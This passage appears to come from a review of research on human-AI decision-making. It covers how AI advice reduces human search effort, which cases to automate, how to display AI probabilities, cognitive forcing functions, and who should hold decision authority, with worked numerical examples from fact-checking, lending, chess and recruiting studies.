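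The guarantee for two possibilities does depend on it. Suppose a reviewer again starts from an even chance and earns 10p for a right label, but her only way to learn more is to read the whole thread, which costs 2p and always reveals the right label. Without advice, she reads every thread and is always right. If an AI's label is right 85% of the time, accepting it earns her 8.5p on average, compared with 8p for reading, so she accepts it and her accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

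This is the situation of the reviewer with the thread, who can only accept the AI's answer or solve the case herself. So Chen and colleagues' guarantee should reassure a platform only if its reviewers can search a little at a time. Hullman and colleagues' skin doctor might be able to, by asking the patient one more question. Someone who must either sign off a contract or reread it in full is more like the reviewer.

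Fixed prices protect net value because a person who reasons correctly can always ignore the advice and run the test she would have run without it. Chen and colleagues prove that entropy pricing protects it too. But they also construct a case with a different measure of uncertainty in which decision quality falls by 22.5% and net value by 21.1%. This can happen only because, in that case, the same test costs more on average after the advice than before it. Few real tests have that property, so the case probably matters more in theory than in practice.

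### A routine category that draws attention away

In Chen and colleagues' other main example, a person sorts patients into four categories. A correct label is worth 30 in each of three serious categories and 5 in a routine one. Each serious category contains about 13% of patients, and the routine category contains 62%. Information is so hard to get that the person can do little better than guess.

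Without AI advice, she never labels a patient routine and concentrates on telling the serious categories apart. The AI divides patients into two groups, one with 80% of the patients, of whom 70% are routine, and one with 20%, of whom 30% are routine. In the larger group, she labels 85% of patients routine and searches much less. Decision quality falls from 4.594 to 4.567, but net value rises from 4.192 to 4.349.

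The loss is only 0.6%, but the AI greatly changes which patients get the right label. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that the share of serious patients labelled correctly falls from about 40% to 19%, while the share of routine patients labelled correctly rises from zero to about 77%. The overall share of right labels rises from 15% to 55%. An evaluator who counted only right labels would call this AI a great success, although it lowers the quality of decisions once the stakes are taken into account. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy separately for each category and recording how advice changes the follow-up review.

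This kind of failure requires unequal stakes and at least four categories. If every correct label is worth the same, accurate advice can't lower decision quality under entropy pricing, no matter how many categories there are. A platform that pays reviewers the same for every label still can't rely on this result, because some mistakes may do more harm than others.

### Advice that is more informative or easier to read

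Improving the AI may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice lowers quality, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative that first lowers quality and then raises it.

In the treatment example, average quality is 0.364 when the AI gives no information. It falls to 0.332 if the AI assesses a random half of patients for severe illness, and to 0.300 if it assesses everyone, even though the advice is then more informative. If the AI also gives a complete and correct diagnosis for a randomly chosen share of patients, quality rises, but it gets back to 0.364 only when that share reaches about 21%. With a complete diagnosis for everyone, it reaches 0.6. A designer who tests one improvement at a time could therefore find that the first few make decisions worse.

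Making advice easier to read can also lower quality. Chen and colleagues extend their model to let the person choose how closely to study the AI's output, with closer study taking more effort. In one numerical example, quality is 3.71 without advice and 3.47 when reading the advice takes no effort. When reading takes modest effort, quality falls slightly further, to 3.45, because she learns less from the advice but still searches less for herself. When reading takes enough effort, she ignores the advice and quality returns to 3.71.

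This result is compatible with the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which drawing the AI's path reduced overreliance. The drawing made the AI's errors visible, whereas the advice in Chen and colleagues' model is accurate but incomplete. Making that advice clearer helps people absorb what it contains, and they may then see less reason to look for what it leaves out.

### Whose measure counts

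Chen and colleagues judge advice by decision quality because, in many workplaces, the person who searches bears the effort privately and an outside observer can't easily measure it. But that effort still matters. In the treatment example, the doctor's payoff already includes the full benefit and harm to her patients. If her testing effort is also a fair measure of her time, the AI makes the doctor and her patients better off as a group, because she saves 0.244 of effort while they lose 0.064. She could also spend the time saved on other patients.

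The conclusion changes if the doctor gives patients too little weight. If the hospital values patient benefit, relative to her effort, more than about 3.8 times as highly as she does, the patients' loss outweighs the effort saved. The reviewer who earns only 4p for a label worth £1 to the platform has the same incentive problem. Even if the hospital's weights are right, a low-risk patient might object, since the doctor saves the time and the patient goes without treatment.

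Cheaper testing can help both sides. With the AI in place, halving the price of testing raises decision quality from 0.300 to 0.505, above the 0.364 the doctor achieved before the AI arrived. A hospital that buys such an AI might therefore benefit from spending some of the savings on faster tests for the patients the AI doesn't flag.

Net value is easier to defend as a measure when the person who searches also bears the consequences. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model a shopping assistant that aims to maximise the shopper's payoff minus her effort. Describing what she wants and looking through the recommendations both take effort, so the assistant limits how many it offers. If she stops before finding the best product for her, she bears the loss herself.

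### What people look at after advice

These results are theorems about ideal reasoners, and real people may have worse reasons to stop searching. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies "correlation neglect", in which a person treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when the two overlap. For example, a reviewer might notice a suspicious word that makes her 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1) that a post breaks the rules. If the AI flags the post because of the same word, she should still be 80% sure. If she counts the word twice, she multiplies 4 by 4 to get odds of 16 to 1 and becomes 94% sure. The paper shows that informative advice can worsen the decisions of someone who makes this mistake.

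Asking people how confident they are could help tell the two explanations apart. Chen and colleagues' doctor knows what she has left unexamined, so her confidence matches her accuracy, whereas someone who counts evidence twice is too confident. Unlike the doctor, the participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments were far more confident than their accuracy justified. In one of those experiments, where people saw the AI's answer without asking for it, those with no money at stake said "I don't know" only about 1% of the time. They treated the question as settled, but the experiment couldn't measure how much they would search because it gave them nothing else to look up.

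Cockpit studies in the 1990s suggested that people search for less information when they receive advice. Researchers studying fact-checking have since measured effort crowd-out, the fall in human effort caused by receiving AI advice. The evidence from other kinds of work is mixed.

Web searches fit the prediction. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* describes a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a standard result in 8% of searches that displayed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. They ended their session after 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of those without. However, Google doesn't add summaries at random, and they may appear more often for simple questions, where people would stop searching sooner anyway. The figures also don't show whether the people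 who stopped had found the right answer.

An eye-tracking study of dental X-rays found no such decline. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, experts spent 54 seconds looking at the X-ray with AI support and 49 seconds without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also spent about three seconds longer on the rest of the screen. The study was preliminary, and people may look more carefully when an eye tracker is recording them.

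People can also change where they look without looking less overall. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI advice, recorded time, clicks and pages visited. In the first task, people who had learned that the system could make errors clicked on the detailed information at one level of the display about 22 times, compared with 12 in the control group. But they spent 121 seconds on the main part of that level, compared with 234. Individual behavior varied widely and each group had only about 30 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a researcher who recorded only total time might have concluded that the warning made people less careful.

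Counts of checking are hard to compare when one display offers more ways to check than another. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, an experiment with chest X-rays, recorded whether people zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened a card of supporting evidence. Only one version of the display had the card, so people who used that version had an extra way to be counted as checking.

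Surveys cover the behavior in the treatment example more directly, but they rely on people's own accounts. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 4 of 65 radiologists said they examined a scan less thoroughly after the AI had found no bleeding. The researchers warn that this doesn't measure what radiologists actually do, since people may be reluctant to admit to this. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking an average of 70% of the text AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the AI more checked less, and those who had seen it make errors checked more. The survey doesn't show whether the passages they skipped were safe to skip.

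## What to show people and which cases to automate

Besides changing the pay, a platform can choose which posts reach its reviewers and what the screen shows them. The theory of search after advice predicts how an ideal reasoner would respond to these choices, but real reviewers may respond differently. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose measuring how reviewers respond and using the results to find the best design.

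### A curve for how people respond

Suppose each case is either true or false, and a calibrated AI displays x, the probability that it is true. V(x) is how often people who see x decide correctly. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. When x is 90%, it would answer "true" and be right 90% of the time, and when x is 20%, it would answer "false" and be right 80% of the time.

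The designer gets more right answers by automating a case when V(x) is below max{x, 1 − x}. An ideal reasoner would never do worse than max{x, 1 − x}, since she could always copy the AI. So automation raises accuracy only if people use the advice badly. It also saves their effort, which V(x) does not include.

For the cases that people still decide, the designer has to choose how much of the AI's assessment to show. One way to show less is to group cases and display the group's average. For example, a platform could mix equal numbers of cases assessed at 24% and 81% and display 52.5% on all of them. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people were right about 73% of the time when shown 24% and 79% when shown 81%, or 76% on average. When shown 52.5%, they were right only about 63% of the time, so this grouping would lower accuracy by 13 percentage points.

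Grouping hurts here because the curve is convex. If V is convex, displaying the exact probability is at least as good as any grouping.

### When hiding information helps

V can be non-convex when AI advice strongly crowds out people's effort. The earlier reviewer is an extreme example. She earns 10p for a right label and can learn more only by reading a whole thread, at a cost of 2p. She reads whenever x is between 20% and 80%, so V(x) is 100% in that range. Just outside it, she accepts the AI's label and V(x) drops to 80%.

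An AI that is right 85% of the time therefore stops her from reading the posts. Suppose it shows an 85% chance of breaking the rules for half of the posts and a 15% chance for the other half. The platform can restore her full accuracy by hiding these figures and telling her only that half of all posts break the rules. But this leaves her worse off, and the extra accuracy is worth her 2p of effort only if a correct label is worth more than about 13p to the platform.

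Such curves may exist outside theory. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which recruiters did better with a less precise AI.

### What the method assumes

Designers can't test every possible display, but they can use V(x) to predict the results of all of them from one experiment, provided that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a display conveys. The predictions hold even if people are biased or lazy, as long as their bias and effort also depend only on that probability.

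This assumption rules out effects of wording. "Probably false" and "24%" must lead to the same accuracy if they convey the same probability.

It also rules out most kinds of overlap between what the person and the AI know. Suppose a reviewer and an AI find the same posts easy. If the AI rates a post 50% because the post is ambiguous, she will struggle with it too. But if the platform mixes posts the AI rates 0% with posts it rates 100% and displays 50% on all of them, she will get most of them right, so a single curve can't describe both situations.

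### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults on Prolific each judged 30 statements, making 45,030 judgments. The statements came from Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. For each one, people saw a link to a Google search and a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They entered their own probability that the statement was true and then learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each statement they classified correctly and could win $20 in a lottery, with better odds if their probabilities were more accurate.

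On average, people were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but there were large differences between cases.

| Probability displayed | AI alone right | People right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was uncertain, but they would have done better by copying it when it displayed a probability below 33% or above 69%.

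When the AI was certain, a person who only wanted to save effort would have copied its advice. People did spend about 40% less time on these statements than on those where the AI displayed 50%, but they still spent time on them and ended up less accurate than the advice.

The curve was roughly convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. The best design was therefore to automate cases with a probability below 33% or above 69% and to show people the exact probability for the rest.

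### Testing the predictions

Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an amendment to their research plan, they committed to testing these policies. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting automated statements as zero.

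| Cases the AI decides alone | What people see on the others | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% or above 69% | The exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Below 40% or above 67% | Only the group's average, 57% | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| None | The exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| None | One of three averages: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
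| None | Only the overall share of true statements, 65% | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the measured result. This is a weaker test for the two policies with automation than it looks, because the AI decided more than half of the cases under both, and the researchers calculated the accuracy of those cases from the AI's own probabilities. Even a fairly large error in the predictions about people would have changed these totals only a little.

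The prediction was furthest off for people who saw no advice and decided every case. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. The method assumes that this kind of overlap doesn't occur, though the overlap had only a small effect here.

Automating the confident cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with showing people the exact probability on every statement. Showing the probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The curve is fairly flat between 33% and 69%, so knowing whether a doubtful statement is at 45% or 60% makes little difference.

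Agarwal and colleagues judge the policies by accuracy, but their time figures allow a rough estimate of how much human work the added accuracy required. Their best policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation, or one more right answer in about 62 statements. At 20 seconds per statement, each extra right answer took about 21 minutes of human work, or about 19 minutes with the advice hidden. That much work might be worthwhile for a claim that millions of people will read, but not for a routine one.

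### Why people underused the AI

People can underuse an AI by giving too little weight to its probability, which Agarwal and colleagues call AI neglect, or by giving too much weight to their own information. To separate the two, the researchers used the answers of people who saw no advice to estimate how useful people's own information was. They then compared how people combined that information with the AI's probability to how an ideal reasoner would.

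The main problem was people's overconfidence in their own information. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting AI neglect would have added only 0.1. Of the statements people rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

A simplified version of the model weights each source of evidence, and the correct weight is 1 when the sources are independent. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6. Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, that a person's own search favors "false" by 2 to 1, and that the AI displays a 75% chance of "true", or odds of 3 to 1. An ideal reasoner would combine these into odds of 3 to 2 for "true", a probability of 60%. With the participants' weights, the odds are 3^0.8 to 2^1.6, or about 2.4 to 3.0, so the probability of "true"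 is 44% and the person answers "false".

An earlier study of professional radiologists, also by Agarwal, Moehring and others, found weights of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologists' own information. In the same example, these weights give a probability of 42% and lead to the same answer, but the reason is different. The radiologists needed to give the AI more weight, while the fact-checkers needed to trust their own searches less. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, and that amateurs may do the reverse. Two studies of such different tasks aren't enough to show whether this is true.

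In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Moehring also said that the radiologists overlooked that the AI had assessed the same X-ray they had, an error called correlation neglect. When the AI was uncertain, they were less accurate with its advice than without it. A hospital with radiologists like these might do better to hide the AI's uncertain assessments.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate the effect of exaggerating the AI's figures to correct underuse, for example by displaying 100% whenever the true figure is at least 75%. This would raise accuracy to 74.7% without any automation if people kept taking the numbers at face value. Once people learned how the numbers were distorted, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% from honest figures.

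### How this fits with evidence of overreliance

Differences in design may explain why these results seem to conflict with the experiments of Shaw and Nave and of Marcoccia and colleagues, in which people accepted many wrong answers from an AI. In those experiments, the researchers made the AI wrong on purpose and gave people no reliable warning. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw calibrated probabilities, answered questions to check that they understood them, and could search for evidence.

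The measures differ too. The share of wrong advice that people accept doesn't show how much right advice they reject, so the same person can look too trusting on one measure and too stubborn on the other. V(x) covers both right and wrong advice, because a calibrated AI that displays 80% is wrong on one in five of those statements.

### What the lost effort cost

Seeing the AI's probability reduced effort. People spent 44.6 seconds per statement with it and 48.3 without it, and they reported using outside sources on 63% of statements instead of 69%.

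However, the information people gathered themselves hardly got worse. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right using only that information. Showing the AI's probability lowered this rate by 0.1 percentage points overall, indistinguishable from zero. The drop was 2.7 points on statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true. On those it rated above 75%, people saved about seven seconds per statement, but the estimated drop was only 0.3 points.

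One possible reason is that the last few seconds of searching rarely turned up anything useful. Another is that the estimate misses some of the lost effort. It is based on time, clicks on the search link and people's own reports of using other sources, so it would not reflect a drop in effort if people opened the same pages but read them less carefully.

### The same calculation with a better AI

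A designer who has measured V(x) can estimate without a new experiment how the best policy changes when the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o, no internet | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
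| Best mix of automation and human decisions | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people would still decide roughly one case in seven but would add almost nothing to accuracy. Most of these cases lie near 33% or 69%, where people are barely better than the AI. If people had to decide every case, accuracy would be 3.4 points lower than with full automation.

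The calculation may overstate even this small role for people, because it assumes that people who see 50% from Sol would be right as often as those who saw 50% from GPT-4o in 2024. The 2024 participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which probably explains part of their advantage. A statement that Sol still puts at 50% after searching the web is likely to be hard for a person with Google too.

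The figures probably also understate Sol's accuracy. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that share is typical, Sol is wrong on 5% or 6% of statements.

### Yes-or-no advice for loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found in *Calibrated Coarsening* that hiding part of the AI's assessment can help. They paid 149 American loan specialists $0.10 per correct decision to judge real loan applications whose outcomes were known. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions.

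| What specialists saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

A yes-or-no signal at 50% beat the exact probability by four points, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it. After adjusting for which applications people happened to see, the four-point advantage falls to about three, with a margin of error almost as large.

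The signal helps by grouping cases where people would go wrong with cases where they wouldn't. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, but a specialist has slight doubts. If she sees "55%", she gives her doubts too much weight and rejects the loan. If she sees "above 50%", the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, so the advice seems stronger and she approves. The threshold matters because "above 30%" would also cover many people who probably won't repay.

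The results differ from those of the fact-checking experiment because the specialists' judgment added nothing to the AI's assessment. The AI had all the information on the application and used it better than they did. Automating every decision would have been the most accurate policy, with the AI right 82% of the time, but lenders often keep a person in charge for legal reasons. If a person has to decide and has no information that the AI lacks, the best display is the one that makes her most likely to agree with the AI.

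Agarwal and colleagues' data support this explanation. When they redefined V(x) as how often people agreed with the AI, the curve was no longer convex, and the best display was a yes-or-no signal that switched at just over 50%. Anyone choosing a display therefore first needs to find out whether people know anything the AI doesn't.

People don't always want the full probability, either. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose, 69 picked it, 45 picked a yes-or-no signal and 35 preferred no AI.

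### Making people think before they accept

A designer can also use cognitive forcing functions, which leave the advice unchanged but make it harder to accept without thinking. They change how much effort a person saves by accepting the advice instead of solving the problem. Someone who has to answer before seeing the advice can't save effort by accepting it, as with the hotel reviews in Haduong and Smith's experiment. A forced wait makes accepting slower, and the person may use the time to think.

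*To Trust or to Think* (2021), the classic test, analyzed data from 199 people who tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals. They had help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

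When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%. People without AI got 49% of these cases right. The three designs did not differ significantly, and people who enjoy thinking benefited more.

Over all cases, however, people were about as accurate with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% without the designs to 67% with them. If those rough figures hold, forcing people to think would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI is wrong in fewer than about one in five cases.

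Forcing also takes time on every case, including the easy ones. A 30-second wait on each of 100 posts adds 50 minutes to a reviewer's work. If the platform pays her per post, she isn't paid for that extra time.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The designs failed especially with people who don't enjoy thinking, whom designers may most need to reach.

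The content of a prompt also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Asking about the effects of changing a step was less effective, but people found it more helpful, so a designer relying on their ratings would have picked the weaker prompt. Using both prompts together was no improvement and may have done harm.

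### Flagging a case without giving the answer

An AI can also alert people to a case that needs attention without giving them the answer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. At critical moments, the AI revealed the best move in some games and only flagged the moment as important in others.

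Revealing the move and flagging the moment both improved play compared with no help. Revealing the move improved play more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Flagging the moment improved the immediate move less but led to stronger play afterwards. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a revealed move from a flag alone, while weaker players got less from a flag.

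The researchers attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort and a loss of rhythm, and one player admitted to becoming lazy. But the revealed move may also lead to positions that the player doesn't understand. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a strong program picks the best move on the assumption that equally good moves will follow, which people may fail to find. In that case, a player could try just as hard as before and still play worse.

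A chess program can recognise a critical moment even when the player can't. An AI that labels posts can flag the ones it is uncertain about, but this misses its confident mistakes. People may need only the flag to handle the uncertain posts. In one of the fact-checking policies, people received only the doubtful statements, without the AI's probabilities, and were practically as accurate as under the policy that showed them.

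## How accurate the AI should be and who should decide

A platform can have both the AI and the reviewer assess a case instead of automating it, and decide in advance whose judgment to follow if they disagree. If the reviewer expects the AI to overrule her, she has less reason to put effort into investigating the case.

### Who has the final say

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models the choice of how accurate an AI should be and whether it or a person should decide. Suppose a hiring manager and an AI both look for someone to fill a vacancy. The best applicant for the firm is worth 1 to the firm and 0.4 to the manager. The manager prefers another applicant, who is worth 0.9 to the firm and 0.8 to her.

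The manager chooses an effort e, which lowers her payoff by e²/2 and gives her probability e of finding out what the applicants are like. The AI finds out with probability a, without lowering anyone's payoff. If it does, it recommends the firm's favourite, and otherwise it makes no recommendation. If neither finds out, the firm hires nobody and gets zero, because hiring blindly is too risky.

If the manager has the final say, she hires her favourite when she has found out who that is, and otherwise takes the AI's recommendation. If the AI has the final say, her search matters only when the AI has found nothing. The firm's average payoffs are:

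Manager decides: 0.9 × e + (1 − e) × a

AI decides: a + (1 − a) × 0.9 × e

Her best effort is 0.8 − 0.4a when she decides and 0.8 − 0.8a when the AI does.

| AI's chance of finding out (a) | Her effort if she decides | Firm's payoff if she decides | Her effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.80 | 0.720 | – | – |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.704 | 0.64 | 0.661 |
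| 40% | 0.64 | 0.720 | 0.48 | 0.659 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.768 | 0.32 | 0.715 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.848 | 0.16 | 0.829 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.900 | 0.08 | 0.907 |

The firm should let the manager decide until the AI finds out more than 87.5% of the time. This depends heavily on how closely her wishes match the firm's. If her favourite were worth 0.7 to the firm instead of 0.9, the AI should have the final say from 25% upwards. (Athey and colleagues also print a shortcut for effort costs like these that would favour the AI in every case, but it turns a ratio upside down. The table follows from their payoff equations.)

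### When a worse AI pays

In this example, the firm does worse with an AI that finds the answer 20% of the time than with no AI, because it loses more from the manager's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. Even a free AI is worth having only if it finds the answer more than 40% of the time.

Athey and colleagues' own example is more extreme. Without an AI, their manager would always find out the right choice, so as long as she has the final say, an AI helps the firm only if it is extremely reliable. The case for limiting the AI is weaker when the person would decide less well without it.

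The table also suggests that a partly degraded AI is a poor compromise. As the AI improves, the firm's payoff first falls and then rises, so the firm should use either the best AI it can get or none. The same holds for all the effort costs in the family that Athey and colleagues use as an example. Holding back part of an AI's ability makes more sense when effort stops suddenly. For example, the reviewer who stopped reading threads when the AI was right 85% of the time would have kept reading with an AI that was right 79% of the time, and would have been right every time.

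A firm can also raise its payoff by making the AI biased. Suppose the AI finds out 60% of the time but recommends applicants who are worth 0.9 to the firm and nothing to the manager, which Athey and colleagues call an "antagonistic" AI. If the manager has the final say, she searches with an effort of 0.80 instead of 0.56 to avoid being left with the AI's choice, and the firm's payoff rises from 0.768 to 0.828. Her payoff, after subtracting effort, falls from 0.397 to 0.320, so she loses more than the firm gains if both payoffs are in the same units.

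Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, find another reason to limit AI. In their model, people work in sequence and each sees whether the previous person made an effort. If one person shirks, the people after them shirk too and the whole project is at risk. That threat helps keep everyone working. An AI that always works stops the shirking from spreading, so the firm has to pay some of the remaining people more to keep them working. The firm may therefore leave some of its AI capacity unused, and it would choose an AI that sometimes shirks if it could.

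A less reliable AI isn't always the remedy for lost effort, however. In the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people work less as an AI becomes more proficient, and output falls if the AI is too unreliable to make up for their reduced effort.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people make better decisions with a worse AI. The participants were 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing website, who earned their usual hourly rate (about $40 on average) plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 résumés and decided whom to interview for a software job based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the résumés from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, and used the test scores to determine the right answers.

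One group had no AI. The other groups had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and the instructions gave its approximate accuracy. Everyone practised on 12 résumés with feedback. The results cover the other 32 résumés and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each figure below for an AI group is the average without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

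| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per résumé | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The recruiters with the 75% AI were right one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's main result uses a score that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision. The group with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

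The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each résumé as those with no AI. The 75% AI made recruiters slower, perhaps because it takes time to decide whether to trust doubtful advice. Athey and colleagues' model predicts that any AI reduces effort, so it can't explain why the 75% AI increased the time they spent.

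The weaker AI mainly helped experienced recruiters, raising their accuracy by 3.1 points compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters. But experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI (10.9 points compared with 16.8). Dell'Acqua argues that they were more inclined to think for themselves, which helps only when the AI makes mistakes.

If the AIs were exactly as accurate on the 32 résumés as advertised, the table implies that recruiters rejected about 95% of the wrong recommendations from the 75%-accurate AI and 31% of its right ones. It seems unlikely that people who were right only 72% of the time alone would catch that many errors. The AI's accuracy on those résumés may have differed from the advertised figure, or the measure of following may not capture how often recruiters actually followed the AI.

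### Whether the AI alone would have done better

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, criticises how people usually describe this experiment. Collins quotes a popular book in which Ethan Mollick describes the recruiters with high-quality AI as lazy and careless, and says they made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none. The comparison with no AI is wrong, because the 85% group was right slightly more often than the group without AI. A 2026 article by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard repeats the paper's warning about "mindlessly following" a very good AI. But the table implies that recruiters rejected more than a fifth of the 85% AI's correct recommendations.

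Collins mainly objects that the usual account omits how well the AI would have done alone. The recruiters who had the 85%-accurate AI were right 74.4% of the time, so their changes to its answers lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even the recruiters with the perfect AI did no better than the 85%-accurate AI would have done alone. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

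The costs support the same conclusion. At $40.25 an hour, the extra time recruiters spent with the 75% AI costs about $13 per 100 résumés, for at most one more correct decision than with the 85% AI. Letting the 85% AI decide alone would save about $21 per 100 résumés and produce ten or eleven more correct decisions.

A real recruiter may know things that an AI doesn't. Dell'Acqua points out that applicants tailor their résumés to get past screening software, which a person might notice. The experiment didn't include such applicants, so it can't show how much a person would add.

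Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the differences between the groups. The instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to these words instead of the percentages. Collins expects the difference in recruiters' accuracy to disappear if the experiment is repeated, but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to reappear.

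Dell'Acqua's theoretical argument for a worse AI assumes that anyone who makes an effort always decides correctly. Mistakes then happen only when the AI is neither useless nor perfect, because people with a useless AI do all the work themselves and a perfect AI is always right. The assumption is far from true for recruiters who are right 72% of the time without AI.

### When the firm wants more checking than the worker

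A worker who earns more by finishing more projects also has to choose how much time to give each one. In the model of *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, each project takes a fixed set-up time, t₀. The AI then attempts it, and the worker spends a time t checking and correcting the result. If the AI is wrong with probability p, the project succeeds with probability 1 − p × exp(−t). The worker chooses t to maximise successes per unit of time:

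(1 − p × exp(−t)) / (t + t₀)

Suppose set-up takes ten minutes and time is measured in ten-minute units, so t₀ is 1. Ten minutes of checking would then fix 63% of the AI's errors. The worker would do best not to check at all once the AI is right half the time, because starting another project would be a better use of her time.

The firm also pays for the AI each time she starts a project. If each success is worth £10 to the firm after her pay, and each use costs £2, the firm wants her to do some checking if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. The table shows an eight-hour day with an AI that is right 55% of the time.

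| | Projects | Successes | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking, as she prefers | 48 | 26.4 | £168 |
| 2.2 minutes of checking each, as the firm prefers | 39 | 25.1 | £173 |

The firm accepts fewer successes because it spends less on the AI. The conflict costs it only about £5 a day, but in the model a failed project has no value but does no harm. If failures did damage, the firm would want more checking.

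Misjudging the AI can do much more harm. Suppose she thinks an AI is right 30% of the time when it is right only 17%. She successfully completes about 16.3 projects per day. The firm then buys an AI that is right 30% of the time, but she thinks it is right half the time and stops checking. Her successes fall to 14.4, below the 15.3 she would manage without any AI. If she had judged the new AI correctly, she would have managed 18.5.

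A firm can benefit when a worker underrates the AI. In the table's example, the AI is right 55% of the time, but a worker who thought it was right only 44% of the time would check for exactly as long as the firm wants. Correcting her mistake would then raise her earnings but lose the firm money.

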